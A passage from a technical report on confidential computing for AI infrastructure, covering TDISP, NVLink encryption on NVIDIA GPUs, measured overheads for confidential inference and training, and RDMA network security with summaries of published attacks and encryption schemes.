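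An operator can also copy less cache data. On the RTX Pro 6000, vLLM was saving 2.3 GiB of cache data to the CPU and reading back very little of it. Yin and Wang configured it to save only data it had already encountered at least twice. The amount saved fell to 2.3 megabytes, and the time to the first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

### Removing the detour with link encryption and TDISP

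All of these fixes work around the staging buffer. A more thorough solution lets the GPU read the VM's private memory directly, which requires two additions to PCIe. The first is link encryption, in which circuits at both ends of the connection encrypt the traffic so that a CPU core no longer has to. The second is TDISP, the protocol a confidential VM uses to admit a device to its protected area.

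The development log of the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025) describes how a device gains access to a VM's private memory. Trusted software on the CPU side opens a secure session with the device's security firmware, and the two set up link encryption. The host then assigns the device to a VM, and this assignment puts the device in a locked state. The VM requests reports on the device and checks them. The host relays these messages, but the VM does not have to trust the host. If the reports pass the VM's checks, the VM moves the device to the running state, and the device can then access the VM's private memory.

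Copies would then work much as they do on an ordinary server. The GPU could fetch data in the background, pinned memory would be fast again, and the scheduler would not have to wait for its tokens. Asad and Grunseid expect this to reduce copying overhead at its source, and to restore direct transfers between GPUs and network cards if both support TDISP. They could not measure this because the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for their server, which had a Xeon 6767P and B200 GPUs.

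TDISP also adds a security risk. At present, a GPU with flawed firmware can read only what the VM sends it. A GPU admitted through TDISP could read any private memory that the VM had opened to it, so the VM would depend more heavily on the GPU's attestation report.

Support is still being added. NVIDIA has advertised Blackwell since 2024 as able to connect in this way, but the CPU, the kernel and the GPU driver must also support it. AMD's version is called SEV-TIO and Intel's is TDX Connect. Linux 6.19 added the shared groundwork and a driver for AMD's link encryption, but only skeletal TDISP support. Link encryption alone may stop someone from tapping the PCIe connection, but it does not let the GPU access private memory. In February 2026, the patch series *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* proposed TDISP support for AMD processors.

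Intel's work is less advanced. In March, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, submitted link encryption patches for TDX Connect and hoped to get them into Linux 7.1, but called that target "quite aggressive". The patches missed that release, and Tng (2026) was still commenting on them on the kernel mailing list on July 4. In the fifth test version of Linux 7.2, the central file for this work had not changed since November 2025. Kernel development had reached version 7.4 by November 2026, so more of the code may have been merged since. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel decided in October to concentrate its confidential computing on TDX, with trusted device connections among the planned additions.

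## Encrypting traffic between accelerators

GPUs that share a model exchange partial results over NVLink many times per token. This traffic bypasses the CPU and its staging buffer, but it crosses circuit boards and switch chips where someone could read or alter it. NVIDIA has changed how it protects these links with each generation.

### From Hopper's open links to Rubin's encrypted rack

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, assigns a server's eight GPUs and the four NVSwitch chips between them to one confidential VM. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs. When NVIDIA released the mode in 2025, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The tenant therefore has to trust the switches, and attestation covers the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs.

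Someone with physical access could still tap the links. NVIDIA conceded this on its developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, and called the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It said that equipment that can decode NVLink is probably hard to get because NVLink is proprietary, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles would hinder a technician with an hour alone in the server room much more than an owner who has the hardware for years.

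Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic with dedicated circuits that, according to another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, run at close to the link's full speed. The switches carry only encrypted data, so the tenant no longer has to trust them to keep the data confidential. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still listed confidential mode on Blackwell for single GPUs only. A customer later confirmed on the forum that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590.

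By July 2026, NVIDIA listed the B200 and B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs in confidential mode. But according to the *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's Kubernetes software, an operator who gives a confidential VM more than one GPU must give it all the GPUs on the host. This restriction seems to come from the software and not the chips, since Yin and Wang ran separate tenants side by side on a B300.

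The Rubin generation extends the protected area from one server to a rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each GPU's NVLink bandwidth doubles from Blackwell's 1.8 terabytes per second to 3.6, so the encryption circuits have to process data twice as fast to keep up.

NVIDIA is now shipping these racks in large numbers. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). On December 1, an NVIDIA vice president said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Sales figures do not show how many customers have turned on confidential mode. NVIDIA claims "near-unencrypted performance" for the full rack in *Confidential AI Solutions* but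 gives no measurements, so the figures below all come from Hopper and Blackwell.

### Why an untrusted switch cannot add

Distrusting the switch has a cost in speed, because on an ordinary server the switch does some of the arithmetic. The GPUs can also carry out an all-reduce without its help, by passing data around a ring. Each of *n* GPUs cuts its list of partial results into *n* chunks. In each of the first *n* − 1 steps, every GPU sends a chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to it. Each GPU then holds one finished chunk, and another *n* − 1 steps carry the finished chunks to everyone. If the list takes up S bytes, the amount each GPU sends is:

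data sent per GPU = 2(*n* − 1) × S / *n*

For eight GPUs, this is 1.75 S. With NVLink SHARP, NVIDIA's system for computing inside the switch, each GPU sends its data only about once. The switch adds the lists and multicasts the result to all the GPUs. This reduces traffic and frees the GPU cores that would have done the adding.

A switch that receives only encrypted data can't add the numbers passing through it. AES-GCM combines each message with a stream of random-looking bits, so adding two encrypted numbers does not produce the encrypted form of their sum. The result would be meaningless and would fail authentication. Some ciphers allow addition on encrypted data, but they are far too slow to use here. The alternative is to give the switch the keys, but then the tenant would have to trust the switch again.

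Confidential mode therefore disables multicast on Blackwell, and all-reduces fall back to encrypted messages between pairs of GPUs. Hopper can keep multicast because its confidential mode trusts the switch. Verma and Drean measured more overhead on Blackwell than on Hopper, and they consider the loss of multicast and slower kernel launches the two main reasons. They regard only the loss of multicast as structural.

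Some GPU functions also stop working, even if they used multicast for only a small part of their work. One popular function combines an all-reduce with the normalization step that follows it. It requires a multicast workspace, so in confidential mode the serving program falls back to slower separate functions. NVIDIA patched SGLang to give the combined function ordinary shared GPU memory instead. Multicast helps little when each GPU sends different data to each of the others, so models that rely mainly on this kind of traffic lose less speed.

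### The slowdown on the link itself

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink traffic among four B200s. The bandwidth figures in the first four rows appear to be totals across all GPU pairs, because they far exceed what one GPU can send.

| Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
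| Reads by the GPU cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Writes by the GPU cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all exchange | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | +10.8 µs |

The paper reports a 10 percent drop in speed for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all exchange, which does not match the speeds it lists. The error also affects Asad and Grunseid's argument that these operations lose less speed than plain copies because overlapping many transfers hides the overhead of each one. The all-reduce loses 16 percent, which is more than copies by the copy engines lose.

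Verma and Drean found a similar pattern on a B300, where large transfers kept 89 percent of their normal speed and each exchange of up to a megabyte took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds. They then ran the same test on Hopper, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted. Large transfers kept 94 percent of their speed, and each small exchange still took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds.

Encryption on the wire therefore can't be the main cause of the fixed delay. Verma and Drean attribute it to bookkeeping in the GPU's secure firmware, which outsiders can't inspect. Each exchange may also begin with a kernel launch. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to a launch on a B200, so the exchange tests may have partly measured that delay again.

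### Serving one model on several GPUs

The best public test of multi-GPU serving uses MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid split it across eight B200s with tensor parallelism and ran it on their patched version of SGLang. Their main test had 32 simultaneous requests, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 2,048. They ran it five times in each mode, in two sessions, and found median overheads of 3.6 and 2.8 percent.

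Shorter answers made the overhead much larger. The last column below is calculated from the throughput figures:

| Answer length (tokens) | Off (tokens/s) | On (tokens/s) | Overhead | Extra time for 32 answers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.8 |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.8 |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 1.0 |
| 2,048, single run | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.3 |
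| 2,048, first session | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% | 0.9 |
| 2,048, second session | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% | 0.7 |

The 1.1 percent figure that the paper highlights for long answers is probably low by chance. Another single run with the same settings gave 4.8 percent, and Asad and Grunseid put the noise in single runs at about 2 percentage points either way, so 3 percent is a better estimate.

Apart from that run, confidential mode added 0.7 to 1 second to each group of 32 answers, regardless of their length. Almost all of the delay must therefore arise while the server processes the prompts rather than during decode. The added delay per token is smaller for longer answers.

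Asad and Grunseid reach the same conclusion about timing and attribute the delay to encrypted all-reduces during prefill. Their numbers make this unlikely to be the full explanation. An all-reduce at 156 GB/s takes 19 percent longer than one at 185 GB/s, so the all-reduces would have to take more than 4 seconds in ordinary mode for encryption to add 0.8 seconds. The ordinary server needed only 4.8 seconds to produce 32 complete answers of 256 tokens. If encrypting the prompts' traffic were the main cause, a test with prompts 32 times as long should have shown a large slowdown, but the confidential server was 0.4 percent faster than the ordinary one. A delay that occurs once per request, or once per batch of prompts, would fit both results better. Slow kernel launches during prefill are one possible cause, since each launch took about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs in confidential mode.

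Results from the same model also show that the fixed delay on small exchanges is avoidable. With a single request, the ordinary server took 5.8 milliseconds per token. At an extra 10 microseconds each, even 50 all-reduces per token, fewer than a model of this size would normally need, would have added half a millisecond, or about 9 percent. The confidential server was instead 2.4 percent faster, a difference close to the noise. SGLang used its own all-reduce function and replayed it inside CUDA graphs, which may have removed the delay.

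Software without such changes performs far worse. When Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM, the time between tokens rose by 118 percent with a single short request and by 49 percent with 32 long requests. These figures include delays from blocked copies and slow launches, which also affect vLLM on one GPU, so they do not measure the slowdown from NVLink encryption alone.

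NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports results between these extremes. The company served Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with a patched version of SGLang. The model needs at least two GPUs because its weights take up about 400 GB in FP8, an 8-bit number format. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, overhead ranged from 2.0 to 7.5 percent and averaged 4.9 percent. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 percent and was highest with 256 requests. The post advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen throughput results reach that figure.

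NVIDIA's ordinary server also ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which speeds up communication between GPUs and can use multicast. The comparison may therefore understate how much speed a finely tuned ordinary server would lose.

### Choosing how to split the model

An operator can reduce the overhead by splitting the model across fewer GPUs, because less encrypted data then crosses the links during each all-reduce. On four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 had an overhead of 1.5 percent, about half its overhead on eight, and still produced roughly 95 percent as many tokens per second as on eight.

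Splitting the model across eight GPUs instead of four was inefficient even without encryption. Two copies on four GPUs each, with 32 requests per copy, should produce about 4,840 tokens per second in confidential mode if they do not slow each other down. One copy on all eight GPUs produced 3,943 with 64 requests. Using two copies would therefore raise throughput by about 23 percent, much more than the overhead it avoids.

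Verma and Drean found the same advantage with Kimi K2.6 on unmodified vLLM:

| Simultaneous requests | Overhead on four GPUs | Overhead on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

Operators can also avoid tensor parallelism in some layers altogether. With data parallelism, each GPU runs the attention layers for different requests, so those layers need no all-reduce. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds some of a mixture-of-experts model's subnetworks and receives only the tokens meant for them. Asad and Grunseid recommend combining the two for long prompts, and support this with a comparison at 32 requests and 256-token answers:

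| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across two GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The two columns differ in the model and the number of GPUs, four for MiniMax and eight for Qwen3.5-397B, as well as in how the work is split. The paper describes the split as the only difference. Qwen also activates 17 billion parameters per token, compared with MiniMax's 6 billion, so a fixed delay is spread over more computation.

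The trend within each column is more informative than the gap between the columns. As prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the extra time for 32 answers rose from about 0.7 to 3.1 seconds on MiniMax but fell from 1.2 to 0.8 seconds on Qwen. We would expect this if splitting the attention layers creates encrypted traffic that grows with the prompt. A fair test would run one model on the same GPUs with and without splitting the attention layers.

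### Counting the encryptions in a training step

Training creates heavier traffic between GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, distributed data parallelism, each GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different examples. After each batch, the GPUs must combine their gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's weights. Each GPU's gradients contain one number for every weight.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted the cryptographic operations in an encrypted ring all-reduce. With *n* GPUs, the all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) steps. In each step, a GPU encrypts the chunk it sends, which includes creating an authentication tag, and decrypts the chunk it receives, which includes checking one. Each GPU therefore performs 4(*n* − 1) operations.

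The training software PyTorch does not wait for the complete list of gradients. It starts an all-reduce whenever it has collected enough of them, so that communication can overlap with computation. If a training step has *k* all-reduces, the total for each GPU is:

operations per step = 4*k*(*n* − 1)

ResNet-50, a small image classifier, needs 5 all-reduces per step, and GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142. On four GPUs, this comes to 60 operations for ResNet-50 and 1,704 (4 × 142 × 3) for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL needs 3,976.

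As GPUs are added, the number of operations grows much faster than the amount of data each GPU encrypts and decrypts. Each operation handles only 1/*n* of the list, so a GPU encrypts and decrypts a total of 4(*n* − 1)/*n* times the list's size, or 3 times on four GPUs and 3.5 times on eight. Adding GPUs therefore adds substantial encryption overhead mainly when each operation has a large fixed delay.

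### The 41.6-fold slowdown

Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, found that GPT-2 XL trained 41.6 times slower on four GPUs when they emulated the encryption of confidential mode. They emulated it with their own programs, running on the GPUs' cores, because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs. The figure is often quoted as the slowdown from confidential mode itself, but no NVIDIA product has shown one that large.

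This method was bound to be slow because AES-GCM's authentication tag depends on each block in turn. The encryption itself suits a GPU, whose cores can process many blocks at once. To make the tag calculation practical, the researchers had to divide each message into chunks with separate tags. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for this work, while Hopper's multi-GPU mode does not encrypt NVLink.

The researchers compared their programs with a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times for the language models differed by an average of 1.3 percent, and those for the two image models by up to 16 percent. But the comparison used one GPU, so it tested encryption between CPU and GPU and could not validate the NVLink results.

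GPT-2 XL was also an unfavorable case because it processed one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the encryption. On four GPUs, training took 8.68 times as long on average across all six models, and 3.29 times as long for ResNet-50. On eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long.

Raising the limit on how much gradient data PyTorch combines per transfer removed most of the slowdown. By default, PyTorch combined about 44 MB of GPT-2 XL's gradients at a time, which required 145 transfers. Raising the limit to 400 MB reduced this to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to protect, but the total time spent on protection fell by 90 percent, and training on four GPUs took 3.03 times as long as in ordinary mode. Raising the limit to 800 MB made things worse, because it saved only one more transfer.

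Fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model, did better still. With emulated encryption, GPT-2 XL ran 21 percent slower on two GPUs. The study may be most useful for explaining why NVIDIA left Hopper's links unencrypted. Its advice to send fewer, larger messages should still help on Blackwell, because small exchanges have a fixed delay there too.

### Training on real hardware

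In June 2026, the vendors Tinfoil and Confidential.ai each published results from a real server with eight GPUs. This report calculates the time ratios for Tinfoil and the throughput losses for Confidential.ai from their published figures.

| Team and GPU | Training job | Time ratio | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential.ai, B200 | Dense model, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 1.13 | 12% |
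| Confidential.ai, B200 | The same model, FP8 | 1.24 | 19% |
| Confidential.ai, B200 | Mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion parameters | 1.11 | 10% |
| Tinfoil, H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22 | 18% |
| Tinfoil, H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 | 32% |
| Tinfoil, B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27 | 21% |
| Tinfoil, B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 | 30% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. This reduces the computation in each step, but the CPU still has to issue many of the same commands, so delays on those commands take up a larger share of the time. This explains why Verma and Drean found larger slowdowns with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on both types of GPU.

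Asad and Grunseid attribute their slowdown entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. That can't be true of training in general, because Tinfoil's H200s lost 18 to 32 percent even though their NVLink traffic was unencrypted. Slow kernel launches and the fixed delay on each exchange are more likely causes of Tinfoil's slowdown.

The two teams ran different kinds of jobs, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Confidential.ai trained its own models with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large-scale training, and its dense model took about 14 seconds per step in ordinary mode. Steps that long can absorb many small delays. Tinfoil used ready-made fine-tuning recipes from another NVIDIA package, NeMo AutoModel, which may give the GPUs less work per command. Neither team ran the other's workload, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the software, the models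 or the GPUs. Tinfoil's figures also come from only one run per mode.

Confidential mode slowed training more in FP8 than in bf16, a 16-bit format. Turning protections on lengthened the FP8 step from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds and the bf16 step from 13.95 to 15.8. Models often train faster in FP8 because the GPU can do 8-bit arithmetic more quickly. Asad and Grunseid argue that communication, which FP8 does not speed up, therefore takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But their FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step even with protections off. A better explanation may be that FP8 training needs extra small operations to keep numbers within the format's narrow range, and confidential mode slows small operations most. Whatever the cause, their advice to use bf16 for confidential training holds for this model.

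## Network cards and traffic between servers

A training job that spans several servers has to send its gradients through network cards, cables and switches that NVLink encryption doesn't cover. On a DGX B300, this traffic uses ConnectX-8 cards, each of which can send up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. Such cards normally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. RDMA achieves delays of a few microseconds but has no built-in encryption (*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, 2026).

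### How RDMA works

In ordinary networking, the operating system handles every packet and controls which program can receive it. RDMA takes the operating system out of the path. A program first registers a region of its memory with the network card, which stores the region's address and generates two numbers. According to *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019), the lkey controls access from the same machine and the rkey controls access from other machines. The program sends the address and the rkey to its partner on another server. The partner can then read or write that region without the program doing anything further.

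Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*, describe what the receiving card does when a write request arrives:

1. It verifies the packet's checksums, then looks up the connection number and the sender's address in its table of open connections.
2. It compares the packet's sequence number with the one it expects next.
3. It checks that the rkey permits this connection to access the requested address.
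4. It writes the data into memory.

None of these steps uses cryptography. The checksums catch accidental damage, but anyone who alters a packet can compute new ones. The rkey is effectively a password, a 32-bit number that every read or write request carries in plain text. Taranov (2020) notes that any endpoint with the rkey can access the memory. The rkey guards against faulty programs and attackers who can't see the traffic, but an eavesdropper can copy it from a single packet.

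*RoCE BALBOA* (2025) traces RDMA to high-performance computing, where this design made sense. A cloud is a very different setting, and the paper observes that a card that bypasses the operating system also bypasses its access controls. The two main forms of RDMA today are InfiniBand, which has its own switches, and RoCE v2, which carries RDMA packets over Ethernet.

Traffic encrypted on the CPU would lose much of its speed. One core of the Xeon in Asad and Grunseid's server can encrypt 13.9 gigabytes per second, so a single 800-gigabit card would occupy more than seven cores to send at full speed. Eight cards would occupy 58 cores, and receiving would take another 58.

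Cloud companies can keep other customers off the network instead. Google Cloud connects its A3 Ultra and A4 GPU machines through a separate RDMA network, which carries up to 3.2 terabits per second between servers. Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* lists RoCE v2 as the protocol for these machines. Separation is a reasonable defense against other customers, but it doesn't protect against whoever runs the network.

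### Published attacks on RDMA

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers on the network or on a connected machine could insert forged packets, access memory without permission and disrupt service. The code that Taranov and Rothenberger released with the study lists ten weaknesses. Several involve predictable values, because the cards generated rkeys with poor randomness and from a fixed starting state, and numbered connections in order. *A Double-Edged Sword* had already warned that many RDMA storage systems register only a few large memory regions, so one successful guess could expose a lot of data.

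*NeVerMore* showed that even a user without administrator rights could insert packets into another program's connection on the same machine, including one that belonged to the operating system. An RDMA packet contains the receiver's connection number but not the sender's, and the cards let two programs open connections to the same destination, so the receiver couldn't tell their packets apart. *NeVerMore* used this to read and alter data on remote disks.

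Researchers examined 31 cards of five models from Broadcom and Mellanox, which is now part of NVIDIA, and found predictable connection numbers on all of them. These models are older than the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8, whose firmware may behave differently. The attack from the same machine also assumes that users share a card without virtualization, which is more typical of a private cluster than of a public cloud.

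Virtual network cards do not fully isolate the programs that share a physical card. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) gave two containers (isolated program environments) separate virtual cards on one BlueField-3. When one container flooded the card with small requests, the other's bandwidth fell from 26.6 to 1.6 gigabits per second, a loss of about 94 percent, although the attacker's traffic stayed below 5 gigabits per second. In another test, three victims each lost more than 90 percent of their bandwidth. The containers had separate connections but shared the card's caches and processing pipelines.

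The test machines had desktop processors, and the victim's normal speed was far below what a BlueField-3 can reach, so the percentages may not apply to an AI server. Encryption would not have helped, because the attacker sent only valid requests on its own connections. Kim and colleagues propose limiting each container's use of the card but have not built this defense.

### Who holds the keys

The main ways to encrypt traffic between servers differ in how many machines have to be trusted with each key:

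| Protection | What one key covers | Who can read the data | What an eavesdropper still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | One cable | Both ends of the cable, so every switch on the route | Ethernet addresses and packet sizes |
| IPsec | Usually all traffic between two hosts | The two hosts | IP addresses and packet sizes |
| PSP | One connection | The two ends of the connection | IP addresses, sizes and, if the operator chooses, part of the inner header |
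| Ultra Ethernet security | A group of cards, or one sender in it | Members of the group | IP addresses, sizes and any headers left unencrypted |

MACsec hides the most from someone who taps a cable, but each switch decrypts every packet and encrypts it again for the next link, so the tenant has to trust the switches. Because the switches can read the packets, they can still add up gradients in transit.

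With IPsec, only encrypted packets pass through the switches. Administrators usually set it up for a pair of IP addresses, so all the users of a host share the same protection. Taranov and colleagues found that IPsec blocked forged packets from other machines, but their same-machine attack still worked between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards because the sending card encrypted the forged packets along with the genuine ones. This weakness matters less on a server with only one tenant.

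Google wanted a separate key for every connection and needed to support millions of connections, with 100,000 new ones per second. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) explains why IPsec hardware could not do this cheaply. A conventional card stores each connection's encryption state in a table. At 256 bytes for each direction, 10 million connections would need about 5 GB, far more than an ordinary card could economically hold.

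PSP, Google's alternative, avoids the table for incoming traffic. The receiving card computes the key for each packet when it arrives:

k = KDF(device key, SPI)

The SPI is a number in the packet's header that identifies the connection. The device key stays inside the card, and KDF is a one-way function like the one that produces the H100's working keys. The sender does have to store its key, which its software can pass to the card with each packet. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the card usually replaces its device key daily and keeps the previous one so existing connections still work. Programs must reconnect before the next replacement.

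PSP's advantage in scale is smaller in an AI cluster, because a card with one connection to each of 10,000 others would need only about 5 MB for a conventional table. Linux supports PSP only for TCP connections so far, with no standard way to exchange keys, so operators can't simply turn it on for RoCE traffic.

### Ultra Ethernet's security layer

Ultra Ethernet is a specification for AI and scientific networks from a consortium of more than 100 members. Its designers included encryption from the start but left it optional. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes how a manager places network cards in a secure domain and distributes a shared key to them. The cards can use that key directly or use it to derive a separate key for each sender. Sharing a key makes large groups easy to manage, but an intruder who extracts it from one member could probably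 read and forge much of the group's traffic.

At high speeds, keys also need frequent replacement. The specification limits the number of packets encrypted with one key to between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵, depending on the security assumptions. An 800-gigabit card sending 4,096-byte payloads produces about 24 million packets per second. It would reach the lower limit in under six seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes, or sooner if several cards shared the key. Replacing keys by hand would be impractical at these rates, so the design can derive new ones automatically as the packet count rises.

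Replay protection has a similar limit. Each encrypted connection must close and reopen after two billion packets, or about every minute and a half at that speed. Reopening securely can take one extra round trip, with a specification target of around 10 microseconds. A second method usually avoids this round trip by having both ends remember where the previous connection's numbering stopped.

### The cost in bytes

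Each protected packet carries an extra header and an authentication tag. IPsec adds 36 bytes to a RoCE packet of either size discussed below. The IETF's *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* specifies two 4-byte fields at the start, AES-GCM adds an 8-byte starting value and a 16-byte tag, and padding and the remaining fields take 4 bytes. The Linux kernel's */linux/include/net/psp/types.h* sets PSP's header and tag at 16 bytes each, and PSP also needs an 8-byte UDP header. Ultra Ethernet adds a 12- or 16-byte header and a 16-byte tag.

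| Protection | Added bytes | Relative to a 4,096-byte payload | Relative to a 256-byte payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 24–32 | 0.6–0.8% | 9–13% |
| IPsec, without an extra IP header | 36 | 0.9% | 14% |
| PSP | 40 | 1.0% | 16% |
| Ultra Ethernet | 28–32 | 0.7–0.8% | 11–13% |

The loss of throughput is slightly smaller, because packets have headers even without encryption. If P is the payload, h the ordinary headers and a the added bytes, the share of a full link's throughput lost is:

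a / (P + h + a)

A typical RoCE v2 packet has 62 bytes of ordinary headers and checksums. IPsec would therefore reduce throughput by 0.9 percent with 4,096-byte payloads and by 10 percent with 256-byte payloads. Gradients and key-value caches travel in large packets, so the extra bytes should reduce their throughput by less than 1 percent. An Ultra Ethernet card can save 4 bytes per packet by dropping an optional checksum that the tag makes redundant.

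### Speed on real cards

These figures assume that the card can encrypt as fast as it can send, but independent tests of this on current hardware are hard to find. NVIDIA advertises MACsec and IPsec circuits in its ConnectX-7, and the first Linux patches for PSP used NVIDIA's driver. In the netdevconf slides *PSP security protocol* (2024), Intel developers described how their cards would support PSP too. AMD markets its Pollara 400 as ready for Ultra Ethernet, but the standard's security layer is optional, so the card may not include it.

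The available measurements mostly compare hardware encryption with software encryption, so they don't show how much encryption itself slows traffic. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) cites one test in which a BlueField card ran IPsec ten times faster than software did. On another card, built around a reprogrammable chip, the gain was about 19-fold for 64-byte packets and 483-fold for 1,500-byte packets. These gains depend as much on the speed of the software baseline as on the cards.

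Encrypting Google's internal traffic in software took about 0.7 percent of the company's CPU time, and PSP hardware reduced that by 0.5 percentage points, according to Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh. They also report a threefold increase in throughput for one-megabyte messages, but that came from combining PSP with a technique that avoids copying data in memory.

AWS's Nitro cards encrypt traffic between supported servers with 256-bit keys, and AWS makes the strongest claim about speed, that this encryption has "no impact on network performance". AWS's *Data protection* extends the claim to EFA, the company's low-latency network for clusters. The claim is plausible because a dedicated circuit can encrypt packets as they pass. However, AWS publishes no measurements with either statement, and customers can't easily run their own comparison because the encryption is automatic.

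AWS also manages the keys. AWS's *Enforce VPC encryption in transit* describes a log where customers can check whether their traffic was encrypted, but AWS itself produces that log. The log helps a customer find an old server that sends unencrypted data. A customer who distrusts AWS would have to encrypt the data before it reaches the card.

### Control traffic

Networks also carry messages that set up connections, configure switches and regulate speed. These messages take up little bandwidth, so protecting them would barely affect throughput, but an attacker who forges them can stop a training job.

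On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager assigns every port its address. A port with a 64-bit management key rejects changes to its settings that don't include the key. Like the rkey, the management key is a password that travels in plain text, and setting it to zero turns the check off. A 16-bit partition key separates groups of machines but does not encrypt anything. On their own InfiniBand cluster, Taranov and colleagues could always change a port's address from a machine where they had administrator rights. The subnet manager corrected the address within seconds, but by then they had begun sending packets under another machine's identity.

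Connection set-up also has weaknesses. The standard RDMA connection manager sends its parameters in plain text, including the secret numbers meant to authenticate disconnection requests. It also generated those numbers predictably and accepted requests from any program on the network. An ordinary user could therefore send a remote application a false notice that its connection had ended, even with IPsec on. The network card kept the connection open, but the applications acted on the notice and closed it.

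Forged congestion signals can slow a connection almost to a halt. When a switch is overloaded, it marks packets, and the receiver then notifies the sender to slow down. RoCE doesn't authenticate these notifications, and a forger needs only the connection number. Taranov and colleagues used forged notifications to slow a connection from 2,713 to 0.04 megabytes per second. IPsec blocks forged notifications from outsiders, but it can't protect the marks, because switches have to write them without having the key.

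Ultra Ethernet leaves the marks unauthenticated for the same reason, but its main method of congestion control depends less on them. The sender also measures how long each packet takes to make the round trip:

| Congestion mark | Round trip | Sender's response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fast | No change |
| Yes | Slow | Reduces speed sharply |
| No | Fast | Increases speed quickly |
| No | Slow | Increases speed gently |

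A forger who only adds marks to fast packets could keep a sender from speeding up but should not be able to slow it down. Slowing the sender would also require delaying packets, and anyone who can do that can already disrupt the connection directly. The damage is therefore limited to denial of service.

### Trusting the card

A network card that encrypts data must be trusted, because it holds the keys and handles the data in plain text. Using the card for fast encryption therefore requires knowing what it is running. The card's firmware hardly matters for secrecy when a confidential VM encrypts the data first.

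NVIDIA advertises secure boot for its ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3, and attestation through SPDM, the protocol its GPUs use. Both features work much as they do on a GPU and take time mainly at start-up. Intel's composite attestation covers only the CPU and GPUs, so a tenant who relies on it learns nothing about the network card. The tenant would need a separate report from the card and some assurance that the report came from the card carrying the traffic.

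A DPU can also enforce rules on its own server. Because it works independently of the host, it can run the firewall, hold the encryption keys and present remote disks to the host as if they were local. If the operator locks the host out of the DPU's settings, which NVIDIA calls zero-trust mode, an intruder who takes over the host can't turn off the DPU's firewall. AWS's Nitro cards similarly encrypt traffic outside the control of the server's operating system.

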